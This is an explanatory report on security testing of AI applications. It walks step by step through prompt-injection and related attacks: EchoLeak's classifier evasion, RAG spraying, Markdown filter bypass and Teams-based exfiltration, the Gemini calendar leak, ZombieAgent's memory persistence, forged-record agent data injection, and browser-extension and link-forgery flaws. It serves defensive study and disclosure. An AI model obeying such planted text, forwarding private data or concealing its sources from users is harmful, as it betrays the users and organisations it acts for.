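# Security testing of AI applications: prompt injection, exploit discovery and the sharing of threat intelligence

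## What is being tested, and what counts as a security flaw?

An AI application is a product that combines a language model with prompts, data sources, tools and ordinary software. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and browsers that fill in forms for their users. Security researchers test these products by attacking them with permission, which they call red teaming, so that the maker can fix weaknesses before a hostile attacker finds them. Some of this work is familiar, because the software around the model has logins, file stores and network connections that fail in the same ways as in other software. The newer work arises because a language model takes instructions in ordinary prose. Anyone who can get text to the model may be able to instruct it, and a product that reads email or searches the web routinely takes in text from strangers.

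### An email assistant and its parts

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read a mailbox, search the company's files and send messages. An employee asks it to find the latest email with her travel itinerary and send the flight number to a colleague.

The assistant's software first assembles an input for the model. The input begins with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, how to use its tools and when to ask before sending. In a production system, it also includes descriptions of the available tools, the earlier turns of the conversation and, as the work proceeds, the output of every tool (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). The model responds to the employee's request with a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software then executes. Here the model calls for a search of the mailbox,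 and the software runs it and adds the emails it finds to the input as retrieved content. The model then uses the longer input to issue another tool call, which sends the flight number on. The assistant is an agent because its model chooses and carries out actions. It may also have a memory, meaning notes that the software saves in one session and inserts into the input of later ones.

Permissions determine what a tool call can reach, and ordinary code outside the model enforces them. They might limit the search to one mailbox and a few shared folders, or hold back any message to an outside address until the employee confirms it. Within those limits, the mail server cannot distinguish good requests from bad ones, because the assistant acts under the employee's login. A call that forwards her password-reset emails to a stranger is technically as valid as one that forwards her flight number.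 Simon Willison, an independent developer who has written about these attacks since 2022, gives a rule of thumb in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that a system is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The email assistant has all three by design.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

The model receives the system prompt, the employee's request and a stranger's email as a single sequence, though a human reader would easily tell them apart. Software converts the whole input into tokens, short pieces of text represented as numbers, and the model computes a likely continuation one token at a time. Developers add special markers, or role tags, to show whether each passage came from the system prompt, the user or a tool. They also train the model to rank these sources, so that it treats text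 from a tool as information and not as instructions. But this ranking is only learned in training, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. A website that looks up a customer by name builds a query in SQL, the standard database language. If the programmer pastes the visitor's input directly into the query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the query to delete a table or read a private one. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database then treats the name as a value and never as a command, whatever characters it contains.

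In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for the same remedy in language models, with one parameter for instructions and another for data. One respondent pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for instruction and input, and injection through the input field still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought a true equivalent would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

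In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous because developers who think of SQL may expect a complete fix that may well never come. David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a component with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into making a request on that party's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so whoever deploys one can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

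*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how role tags affect a model's internal activations. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify a passage's role from those activations. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag, and then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags, which indicates that the style of the text outweighed its tag. A classifier can pick up a signal that plays no part in the model's behaviour, but Ye and colleagues also examined 1,000 attempts at exfiltration, the moving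 of private data to a place the attacker can read. The success rate rose from 2% among the attempts with the least measured role confusion to 70% among those with the most.

A planted instruction does not always work, and training a model to favour the developer's instructions lowers the odds that it will. Rijo calls such a ranking of instructions "a preference, not a partition". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports much the same view from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Fogel told a conference in June 2026 that no reliable mechanism yet enforces privilege boundaries between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content.

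### Who attacks whom

The firm Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", according to Rijo. It became public that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, abandoning a translation task because the sentence to be translated contained a conflicting instruction. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" a day later. In November, Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022) examined two aims an attacker might have. Goal hijacking makes the model do a task the attacker chose. In their experiments, this meant printing a target phrase instead of doing the assigned work, according to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Prompt leaking extracts the system prompt.

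In all these cases the attacker types into the application, which is called direct prompt injection. The target is the company that built or runs the product. When a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot in September 2022 that replied to posts about remote work, strangers soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten the president. An employee could try something similar on the email assistant, perhaps to make it search a folder that is protected only by an instruction in the system prompt.

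In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the victim is instead the user, who has done nothing unusual. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, observed that earlier work had assumed a malicious user. They showed that an attacker with no access to an application could plant instructions in content that the application would later retrieve. They found that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page from the browser's sidebar.

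An attacker can deliver a prompt injection to an email assistant simply by sending an email. In a May 2023 talk, Willison gave the example of an imaginary assistant named Marvin, which receives a message telling it to search for password-reset emails, forward them to the attacker, and delete both the forwards and the message itself. Greshake and colleagues noted that the compromise can outlast the session if the assistant copies such text into its memory. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, similarly assume an attacker who controls a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. In their tests, the attacker also sees the conversation so far, which a real outsider seldom could.

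A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is attacking the developer's safeguards, and doesn't need an application around the model to do it. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, counts an attack as prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. In March 2024 he thought the most common harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, but that judgement depends on how much dangerous help a model can give.

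The categories overlap. Many products keep some of their content rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreak techniques can defeat a filter that itself relies on a model. Usage is also unsettled. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, both OWASP's 2025 list of leading risks and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This is reasonable, since both attacks work through crafted input, but keeping the terms separate is more useful because it helps a tester predict what a safeguard will miss. A filter trained on jailbreaks detects requests for forbidden content. An email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures contains nothing forbidden, and the same request would be proper if it came from the employee.

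### When odd behaviour becomes a security flaw

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security rules, and an exploit is the input or procedure that takes advantage of it. A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass from a party with less authority to a part of the system with more, so software has to check them. A strict example in Microsoft's severity classification for online services is the boundary between customer organisations. Each organisation has its own tenant, and a server-side flaw that lets an attacker in one tenant reach any other tenant's data is a cross-tenant vulnerability.

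In the email example, a trust boundary runs between outside senders and the employee's mailbox. Before the company installed the assistant, a sender could do little more than add a message to that mailbox. Now the sender's words enter the model's input alongside the developer's, and the model's output controls tools that act with the employee's authority. The mail server used to enforce the boundary, which now depends on how the model has learned to rank its sources.

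Models also behave oddly when nobody is attacking them. Willison describes a chatbot that someone built on his software's documentation, which answered a question about the meaning of life as a witty gerbil. The search step had retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt that called for a gerbil, and the model followed it. The mechanism was that of an indirect prompt injection, but nobody had planned it or gained from it. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) attributes the difficulty of deciding what counts as a flaw to the specification. If the specified behaviour is to respond helpfully, a researcher who provokes an unhelpful answer has not necessarily found a bug.

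Odd behaviour in an AI application is a security flaw when it gives someone access, data or an action to which they were not entitled. Microsoft applied a similar test in the late-2024 rules of its reward programme for Copilot, its AI assistant, where it asked for flaws with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on customers' security. Its severity guide for AI systems also treats security vulnerabilities and harmful AI-generated content as separate matters. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, clearly counts as a security flaw because one crafted email could draw out private data. It has a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for a known vulnerability.

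The harm a prompt injection can do depends as much on the application's permissions as on how easily the model is tricked. David C measures the impact of an injection by the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. A sentence that makes an assistant forward password-reset emails would do very little against a translation service that has no mailbox and cannot send anything.

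Some cases are harder to classify. In one scenario built by Dziemian and colleagues, text in a marketing email gets an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. No data leaves the mailbox, but an outsider has altered it, which no sender is entitled to do. If the assistant only produced the misleading summary, without marking the message as read, it would be less clear that this was a security flaw. Greshake and colleagues count manipulated summaries among the threats, and the user may miss her deadline either way. Yet people have always been able to send misleading emails, and a vendor might reasonably treat a bad summary as a quality problem. The case for calling it a security flaw is strongest when the controlling text is hidden from the user, because she can't judge it for herself. A leaked system prompt is also hard to classify, because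 it is of little use to an attacker if it only sets the assistant's tone but very useful if a developer put a password in it.

Microsoft's Copilot programme required a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version of the product, but according to tianpan.co, a model's misbehaviour may not recur on a second attempt. A flaw that appears only occasionally can still do harm. If each malicious email independently has a 5% chance of working, an attacker who sends twenty has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once.

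### Attacks on AI and attacks with its help

News reports and industry figures often use "AI attacks" to mean both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. A criminal who uses a language model to write convincing phishing emails is using AI to attack people. The model may be working as its developer built it, or the criminal may have jailbroken it first, but the victim is whoever reads the email. In an attack on an AI system, the target is the application itself. An email to an employee who has an AI assistant in her mailbox could be either kind. If it persuades her to type her password into a false website, the attacker has deceived her without compromising the assistant, even if a language model wrote the email. An attacker whose email contains text that makes the assistant forward her files has compromised an AI application, and doesn't need AI to write that text.

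An attack can both target AI and use it. Greshake and colleagues warned that an injected assistant might recommend a fraudulent site to its user, who may trust the assistant more than a stranger's email, or might send the injection on to the user's contacts as a worm. Researchers also use language models to search for weaknesses in other AI applications. Both cases count as attacks on AI because the target is an AI application, so sorting incidents by the attacker's tools will give a misleading idea of how often anyone attacks these products.

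## How does planted text make an AI application act for an attacker?

EchoLeak is the most fully documented case of planted text extracting private data from a widely used product. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, built a working version of the attack in January 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which businesses use alongside Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. The group reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details came out in June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

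*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the account from Aim Labs, which discovered the attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, later worked through the attack from public material and matched each step with the protection that should have stopped it. They did not reproduce the attack, so all the technical evidence comes from Aim Labs.

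### EchoLeak, link by link

The attack began with an email. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searched her mailbox as well as her files, internal websites and Teams chats. Microsoft used a classifier trained to detect prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would help only to a limited extent, because many legitimate work emails also contain requests to collect information and pass it on.

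An email in a mailbox has no effect until the assistant retrieves it. Retrieval systems commonly convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning near one another, and then fetch the passages closest to the user's question. A short email has only one embedding, so it comes up for few questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email, which the system would split into chunks, and repeated the instructions under headings on everyday subjects such as staff onboarding and leave. Ravia calls this RAG spraying, after retrieval-augmented generation, which adds retrieved text to a model's input.

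Aim Labs had considered a subtler method, changing a few characters at random, which leaves a text readable to a language model but can move its embedding a long way. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where identical texts score 1. A phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science scored higher than that. But Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it could not place altered copies deliberately, and the plain headings were enough. Ravia reports that the email came up for questions on various topics but does not give a rate.

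The search worked as Microsoft had built it to, so no filter failed at the retrieval step. Reddy and Gujral classify the fault as a violation of least privilege, the rule that a component should have only the access its task requires. Copilot put a stranger's email into the same input as internal documents, so the model could act on the email and read the documents.

The next instruction in the planted text was to pick out the most sensitive information available. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is an example of the confused deputy described in the previous section, because the email lacks privileges and Copilot, the deputy, has them. Only the model's training could prevent this step, because Microsoft's remaining protections acted on Copilot's answer.

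An attacker could have taken anything in Copilot's input at that moment, including the conversation so far, the documents retrieved for the current question and details such as the user's name, but not everything the employee was entitled to open. Someone asking about parental leave would have exposed much less than someone asking about a planned merger. For the merger question to expose anything, Copilot would also have had to retrieve the planted email.

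Copilot could not send email on its own, according to Reddy and Gujral, so Aim Labs used the text of Copilot's answers to get the data out. The email instructed the model to write a link to the attacker's server with the stolen information in the final part of the address, which the receiving server records. Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot stripped links to outside sites from its answers. Those answers use Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text, which allows several ways of writing a link. The filter recognised the usual one but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line.

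At this stage the employee still had to click the link. Aim Labs removed that requirement by having the model write an image instead, since a browser fetches images as soon as it displays a page. The same variant notation got the image past the filter, but the browser blocked it because the attacker's server was not on Microsoft's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the page could load material.

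But Microsoft's own domains were on the list. The researchers first found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a Teams preview service that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which passed the request to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. Copilot would normally have cited the email as a source, so the email asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons.

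"Zero-click" here means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. She does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email, but Reddy and Gujral assume only that she uses the assistant occasionally.

The link filter missed a case, and the list of permitted sites included an overly generous exception. These are ordinary software faults that a vendor can repair. The scope violation is harder to repair. Reddy and Gujral chart which remedies they expect to stop which steps, but they did not test their predictions. They predict that a stricter policy on loading images would stop the zero-click leak, and that labelling outside text as untrusted would not. Ravia recommends guardrails that detect scope violations while the application runs, and mentions that Aim Labs has developed some.

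### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

EchoLeak depended on three conditions. Copilot had access to company files, it read a stranger's email, and it could cause a request to an outside server. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives a rule of thumb about this combination, which he calls the lethal trifecta. The second condition covers any mechanism by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model, and the third covers any ability to communicate externally that someone could use to steal data. Removing the conditions from the email assistant one at a time shows what each contributes.

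Suppose first that the company moves the assistant to an enquiries mailbox that holds nothing confidential. An attacker who plants an instruction there can no longer steal confidential information, but can still make the assistant send messages. That leaves a risk of fraud, because a fake invoice from the company's real address is more convincing than one from a stranger's.

Suppose instead that the assistant keeps its access but reads only what colleagues have written. An outsider's email then never reaches the model. But the employee's travel itinerary comes from an airline, so the assistant can no longer do the job she gave it. Outside text also ends up in internal records. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 36 attacks on applications built on language models, includes ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. The attacker submitted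 the planted text through a web form for sales enquiries, which put it among the customer records that the agent would later read.

The third possibility is to restrict where the assistant can send data, for instance by letting it send mail only to colleagues. The employee loses little, probably less than with the other two changes, because the person waiting for her flight number is a colleague. But it is hard to block every route. Copilot had no tool for sending mail, so EchoLeak got data out through the display of Copilot's answers. ForcedLeak sent data to a domain that was still on the product's list of permitted sites although its registration had expired. The researchers showed that an attacker could buy the domain for $5.

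Even if the assistant has no way to send data out, planted text could still make it delete a message or hide a deadline. The trifecta is a test only for data theft, so an application that passes it may be open to other kinds of harm.

### A calendar entry that carries data, and a memory that keeps the order

Data can leave an application through an action that doesn't look like communication. In January 2026 the security firm Miggo described an attack on Gemini, Google's assistant, that used only calendar entries. The attacker sends the victim a meeting invitation and uses its description field to instruct Gemini to summarise her private meetings and write the summary into a new event. The instructions have no effect until the victim asks Gemini something like whether she is free at the weekend, and Gemini reads her calendar, including the invitation, to answer. Gemini creates the new event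 with its ordinary tool call for doing so, according to Hackread's *Google Gemini AI Tricked Into Leaking Calendar Data via Meeting Invites*.

The new event carried the data out. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* reports that Gemini added the attacker to the event, which would let the attacker read it. No email left the mailbox and no browser contacted an unfamiliar server, so a link filter like Copilot's would have had nothing to remove. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the flaw had already been mitigated when Miggo published its findings.

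Calendar invitations had carried planted text before. Brodt and colleagues list a demonstration from August 2025 in which an invitation made Google's assistant operate smart-home devices and start covert surveillance through Zoom. Miggo also used the calendar to get data out. An attacker can do the same with any tool that writes where outsiders can read, including tools that write to shared documents or public comment threads. Designers who list only the tools that "send" something will miss these tools.

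EchoLeak and the calendar attack each worked only if the user asked a question that made the assistant retrieve the planted message. ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT found by the security firm Radware, does not need such a question. ChatGPT can connect to services such as Gmail, Outlook and GitHub. Its memory feature is on by default, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*. The attack starts as a conventional indirect prompt injection, with instructions in an email or file. In its more advanced form, those instructions make ChatGPT save the attacker's rules in its long-term memory. The software then supplies the rules in each new conversation, so the data theft continues without another email, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*.

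In EchoLeak, the model had to write an address containing the stolen text. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ZombieAgent instead used fixed addresses that the attacker had supplied, and leaked one character at a time. If each address stands for a character, the order in which the agent opens them spells out the data. Forbidding the agent to build new addresses does not prevent this, because it only opens the ones supplied. OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails the agent could open. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates the patch to 16 December 2025.

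Radware also found that the attack could spread to the victim's contacts and other email recipients. Greshake and colleagues had warned in 2023 that such attacks could persist and spread by email, and another researcher had planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory in September 2024. ZombieAgent combined persistence and spread in one attack on ChatGPT, which has more than 800 million weekly users, according to Radware.

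### Forged facts instead of orders

In the attacks described so far, the planted text contains instructions to do something the user did not ask for. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that leave the user's task unchanged but falsify the information the agent relies on to carry it out.

When the email assistant searches a mailbox, the software returns each message as a record, with labels and punctuation separating the fields. The mail service supplies some of the values, such as the sender's address, and the agent has reason to trust them. The outsider who sent the message wrote the subject and the body. In agent data injection, the attacker imitates the labels and punctuation in the body, so that the first record appears to end and a second appears to begin, with the name of a colleague, Alice, in the sender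 field. The model may then read the stranger's single email as two, the second from Alice.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the sales figures to the address in Alice's latest email. The assistant finds an email from the attacker that appears to come from Alice, takes the address from it and sends the figures there. The attacker's email doesn't need to contain any instructions, because the assistant is following the employee's request.

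Choi and colleagues set out the difference formally. Let *I* be the instructions in the model's input, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the text that the attacker adds to *U*. The sign ≈ means that the model's output is almost the same. Slightly simplified, the two attacks are:

- Instruction injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)
- Agent data injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

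In the first case, the model responds as though the attacker's text were part of its instructions. In the second, it responds as though the text were reliable information from the software.

SQL injection also relies on planted punctuation. One established precaution is escaping, in which software adds a character before each risky mark so that the database reads it as plain text. A database parser always applies that rule, but Choi and colleagues found that language models often treated escaped marks, and others that no parser would accept, as real boundaries. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that the style of a passage can outweigh its tag.

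The researchers tried the method on products in use. Browser agents often work from a summary of a web page that numbers every button and link. An attacker can post a review on a shop's site containing a fake entry for a "read more" button, with the number of the real "buy" button. When another user asks for a summary of the reviews, the agent tries to click "read more" and buys the product instead. The attack worked against Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which labelled the elements at random, so the attacker could not predict which label to copy.

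Coding agents were vulnerable to two further versions of the attack. In one, a comment on a public software project contained a forged second comment that appeared to come from a maintainer, and an agent told to apply the maintainer's fix ran the attacker's command. In the other, the description of a proposed code change included a forged record showing that the agent had already fetched the code and found it harmless, and the agent approved the real change without looking at it. Both versions worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The three companies acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied when the paper appeared.

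Defences that look for commands miss these attacks. An input classifier is trained to detect attempts to redirect the model, but a forged sender's name does not redirect it. Training a model to rank instructions above data does not help it tell reliable data from unreliable data. A second model that compares the agent's actions with the user's request will find that they match. In the researchers' tests, defences that kept the success rate of ordinary injections below 1% let through up to 50% of these attacks.

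Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. The coding agents asked for approval before running a command, but they based their explanation on the forged comment, so the user would read that a maintainer had recommended the fix. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't identify the element it was about to click.

The two kinds of attack are less distinct than the formulas suggest. The forged maintainer's comment contains a command, which looks legitimate only because the user asked the agent to follow the maintainer. An attacker also doesn't always need to forge a record. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep information from one request to the next, points out that a value chosen by an attacker, such as the bank account for a transfer, can do harm even when the agent follows exactly the steps the user intended. If an employee asks the assistant to pay a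 false invoice, the agent is defrauded much as a person might be. A forged record is worse because it corrupts the detail that a careful person would check.

### Is planted text a kind of malware?

Brodt and colleagues argue that the term "prompt injection" is now too narrow for attacks that persist, spread and take new instructions. They propose "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware. They describe these attacks with a seven-stage version of the kill chain, a model that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to divide an intrusion into stages at which a defender might interrupt it. They coded 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by the stages each one reached, and the totals below are sums of their entries.

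| Stage | What happens | Attacks coded with it, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes a refusal or restriction, as a jailbreak does | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model report what data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives beyond one use of the model | 17 |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
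| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data | 36 |

Brodt and colleagues write in their abstract that "at least twenty-one" attacks passed through four or more stages, but their breakdown by period adds up to 22: none of the three attacks from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since. No attack went through more than five stages. They conclude that prompt injection has grown from a trick into a multistep way of delivering malware.

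Some of the cases fit the description. In October 2024 a researcher used a web page to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it check a page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, for further commands. The attacker could then change the commands without tampering with the victim's account again, much as the operator of a conventional botnet does. Morris II, a worm demonstrated in March 2024, made email assistants copy the planted text into the messages they sent, where other assistants would read it. ZombieAgent both persists like the ChatGPT attack and spreads like Morris II.

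The count of 22 is less certain because it depends on a broad definition of persistence. In malware, persistence usually means that the attacker has changed the machine so that the malicious program survives a restart. Brodt and colleagues count both planted text that enters an assistant's memory and text that stays in an email or document until a search happens to retrieve it. Nine of their 17 cases of persistence are of the second kind, including EchoLeak, which counts only because its email stayed in the mailbox, as any email would. If those nine don't count as persistent, 17 of the 36 attacks reach four stages, and EchoLeak has three.

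EchoLeak's privilege escalation is also doubtful. The entry for that stage refers to Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved content, which the product did for every user. The planted email did not have to overcome a refusal. On a strict reading, EchoLeak had only two stages, entering the input and taking the data. It was still a critical vulnerability, so the number of stages is a poor guide to how much harm an attack can do.

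The growth over time also needs careful interpretation. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, and only three cases represent 2023. Products also changed in the same period. Attackers could not plant instructions in an assistant's long-term memory before it had one, or spread a worm by mail through an assistant that could not send mail. The increase is evidence that applications now have more features that attackers can use. It is weaker evidence that attackers have become more capable, and it does not show how often anyone outside research attempts such attacks.

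Planted text is also less predictable than malware. A malicious program executes the same instructions each time, but a model may follow planted text once and ignore it the next time. Brodt and colleagues include this difference in their comparison of prompt injection with older injection attacks. In several of their cases, the text only got an agent to run code, and a conventional malicious program then took over the machine and maintained the attacker's control. Security teams already have methods for dealing with such programs.

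Agent data injection does not fit the scheme well. An attacker who forges a sender's name does not need to overcome a refusal, or to keep anything in place once the assistant has sent the figures. The attack would pass through two stages at most, so a company that ranked threats by the length of the chain would put it near the bottom of the list.

Comparing planted text to malware is most useful for deciding where to put protections. Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that planted text will get in and to limit what it can do afterwards, for example by requiring confirmation before an assistant writes to its memory. Many of the mitigations they reviewed address the first two stages, but few address spread or remote control. Their advice holds whether or not one calls the text malware. It applies to EchoLeak, where one fewer exception in the list of permitted sites would have kept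 the data from leaving through Teams.

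## Which flaws lie in the software around the model?

EchoLeak relied on both planted instructions that the model followed and ordinary faults in the software around it. Such faults can be enough on their own. If the software starts the assistant's tasks at a stranger's request, or runs a stranger's code on the assistant's server, the attacker does not need the model to follow a planted instruction, so training the model to resist such instructions does not prevent the attack.

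It is useful to sort these flaws by the component that fails, because that largely determines who can repair them.

| Component | What goes wrong | Case | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The product treats another program's action as the user's | Claude for Chrome | The vendor, through an update |
| Set-up link | Opening a link carries out instructions contained in it | ChatGPT Workspace Agents | The vendor, on its own servers |
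| Connector | An outside tool brings in hostile text or commands | Custom connectors in Flowise | The application's developer and whoever installs the connector |
| Server | The software runs input as code | Flowise | The developer, and then every operator who has to update |
| Identity | Code gets more rights than the person who supplied it | Google's Vertex AI | The cloud provider, or a customer who changes the defaults |
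| Supply chain | Loading or installing a file runs its author's code | Pickle files, a Claude Code plugin | Whoever chooses the file or its format |

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome, or Claude in Chrome, is Anthropic's browser extension, which lets the model read and operate web pages in accounts where the user is already logged in. In late April 2026 the security firm LayerX found that another extension in the same browser could take control of the assistant. Claude for Chrome accepted messages from anything running on claude.ai, Anthropic's own site, without checking which script had sent them. LayerX, which named the flaw ClaudeBleed, said an attacker could, for example, ask the assistant to summarise the user's last five emails, send them to an outsider and delete the sent message.

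Anthropic's first fix added checks in the extension's standard mode, but LayerX bypassed them by switching the extension to a privileged mode without the user's knowledge. In May, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks with prompts it had written. Three are practice tasks for new users, three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

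Another firm, Manifold Security, then found that any extension able to run a script on claude.ai could still start these tasks. Each task begins when the user clicks a certain element on the site. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check, so an extension could forge the click. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* explains that Anthropic had limited which tasks a caller could request but had not restricted which callers could request them.

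The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80 of the extension and confirmed the flaw. The attack works only if the user has already installed a malicious extension. In the default mode, the user must approve the forged task before the assistant reads anything. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs immediately. Manifold rates the severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" turned on.

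Manifold says that one line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts would fix the flaw. It reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because the still-open ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem. The relevant code had not changed by 7 July, and The Hacker News found no patch as of 14 July. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose*, version 1.0.81 came out on 16 July, but it was not clear whether it fixed the flaw.

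Manifold also found that the extension's side panel skips its permission checks if its own address contains a certain setting. Anthropic replied that only the extension adds this setting, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. That reply is fair as long as no other bug lets an outsider set the address.

Anthropic took the extension out of beta in August, with built-in defences against prompt injection, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). Such defences do not address a forged click, because the prompt that runs is Anthropic's own. The flaw is the same whichever Claude model the user selects. Manifold nevertheless classes the attack as indirect prompt injection under OWASP's list. That label could lead a developer to work on the model's resistance to hostile text when the fault is in the code that handles clicks.

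### A link that builds an agent

OpenAI's Workspace Agents can use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and can run on a schedule. An employee creates an agent by describing it to a builder, a conversational assistant that chooses the settings and publishes the agent. In June 2026 the security firm Zenity Labs found that a link to the builder could include the opening instruction, which the page submitted as soon as it loaded. An attacker could therefore send an employee a genuine chatgpt.com link that built an agent of the attacker's choosing when the employee clicked it.

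This is a form of cross-site request forgery, an old weakness in websites, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* classifies it the same way. When a user is logged in to a site, the browser attaches proof of the login to its requests to that site, even when someone else's link or page triggers them. Without further checks, the site cannot distinguish these requests from ones the user intended. Sites usually protect against this by requiring a secret value that only their own pages can supply, or by asking the user to confirm the action.

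The researchers' link made the builder create an agent and attach the services the victim had already connected to ChatGPT. No consent screen appeared, because she had approved those connections earlier. The builder then changed the agent's Outlook setting from always requiring approval to never requiring it. It published the agent and gave it several staggered hourly schedules, so the agent ran every five minutes. On each run, the agent searched the victim's inbox for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and mailed back the results.

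The builder also started the agent in Preview Mode, which is meant for testing. Preview Mode used the real accounts and the new approval settings, so the test run itself carried out the attack. The victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have at least one service connected, but she did not have to do anything after the first click.

The attacker's words did reach a model here, but the page had submitted them as the user's own request. Even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would therefore have given them the user's authority.

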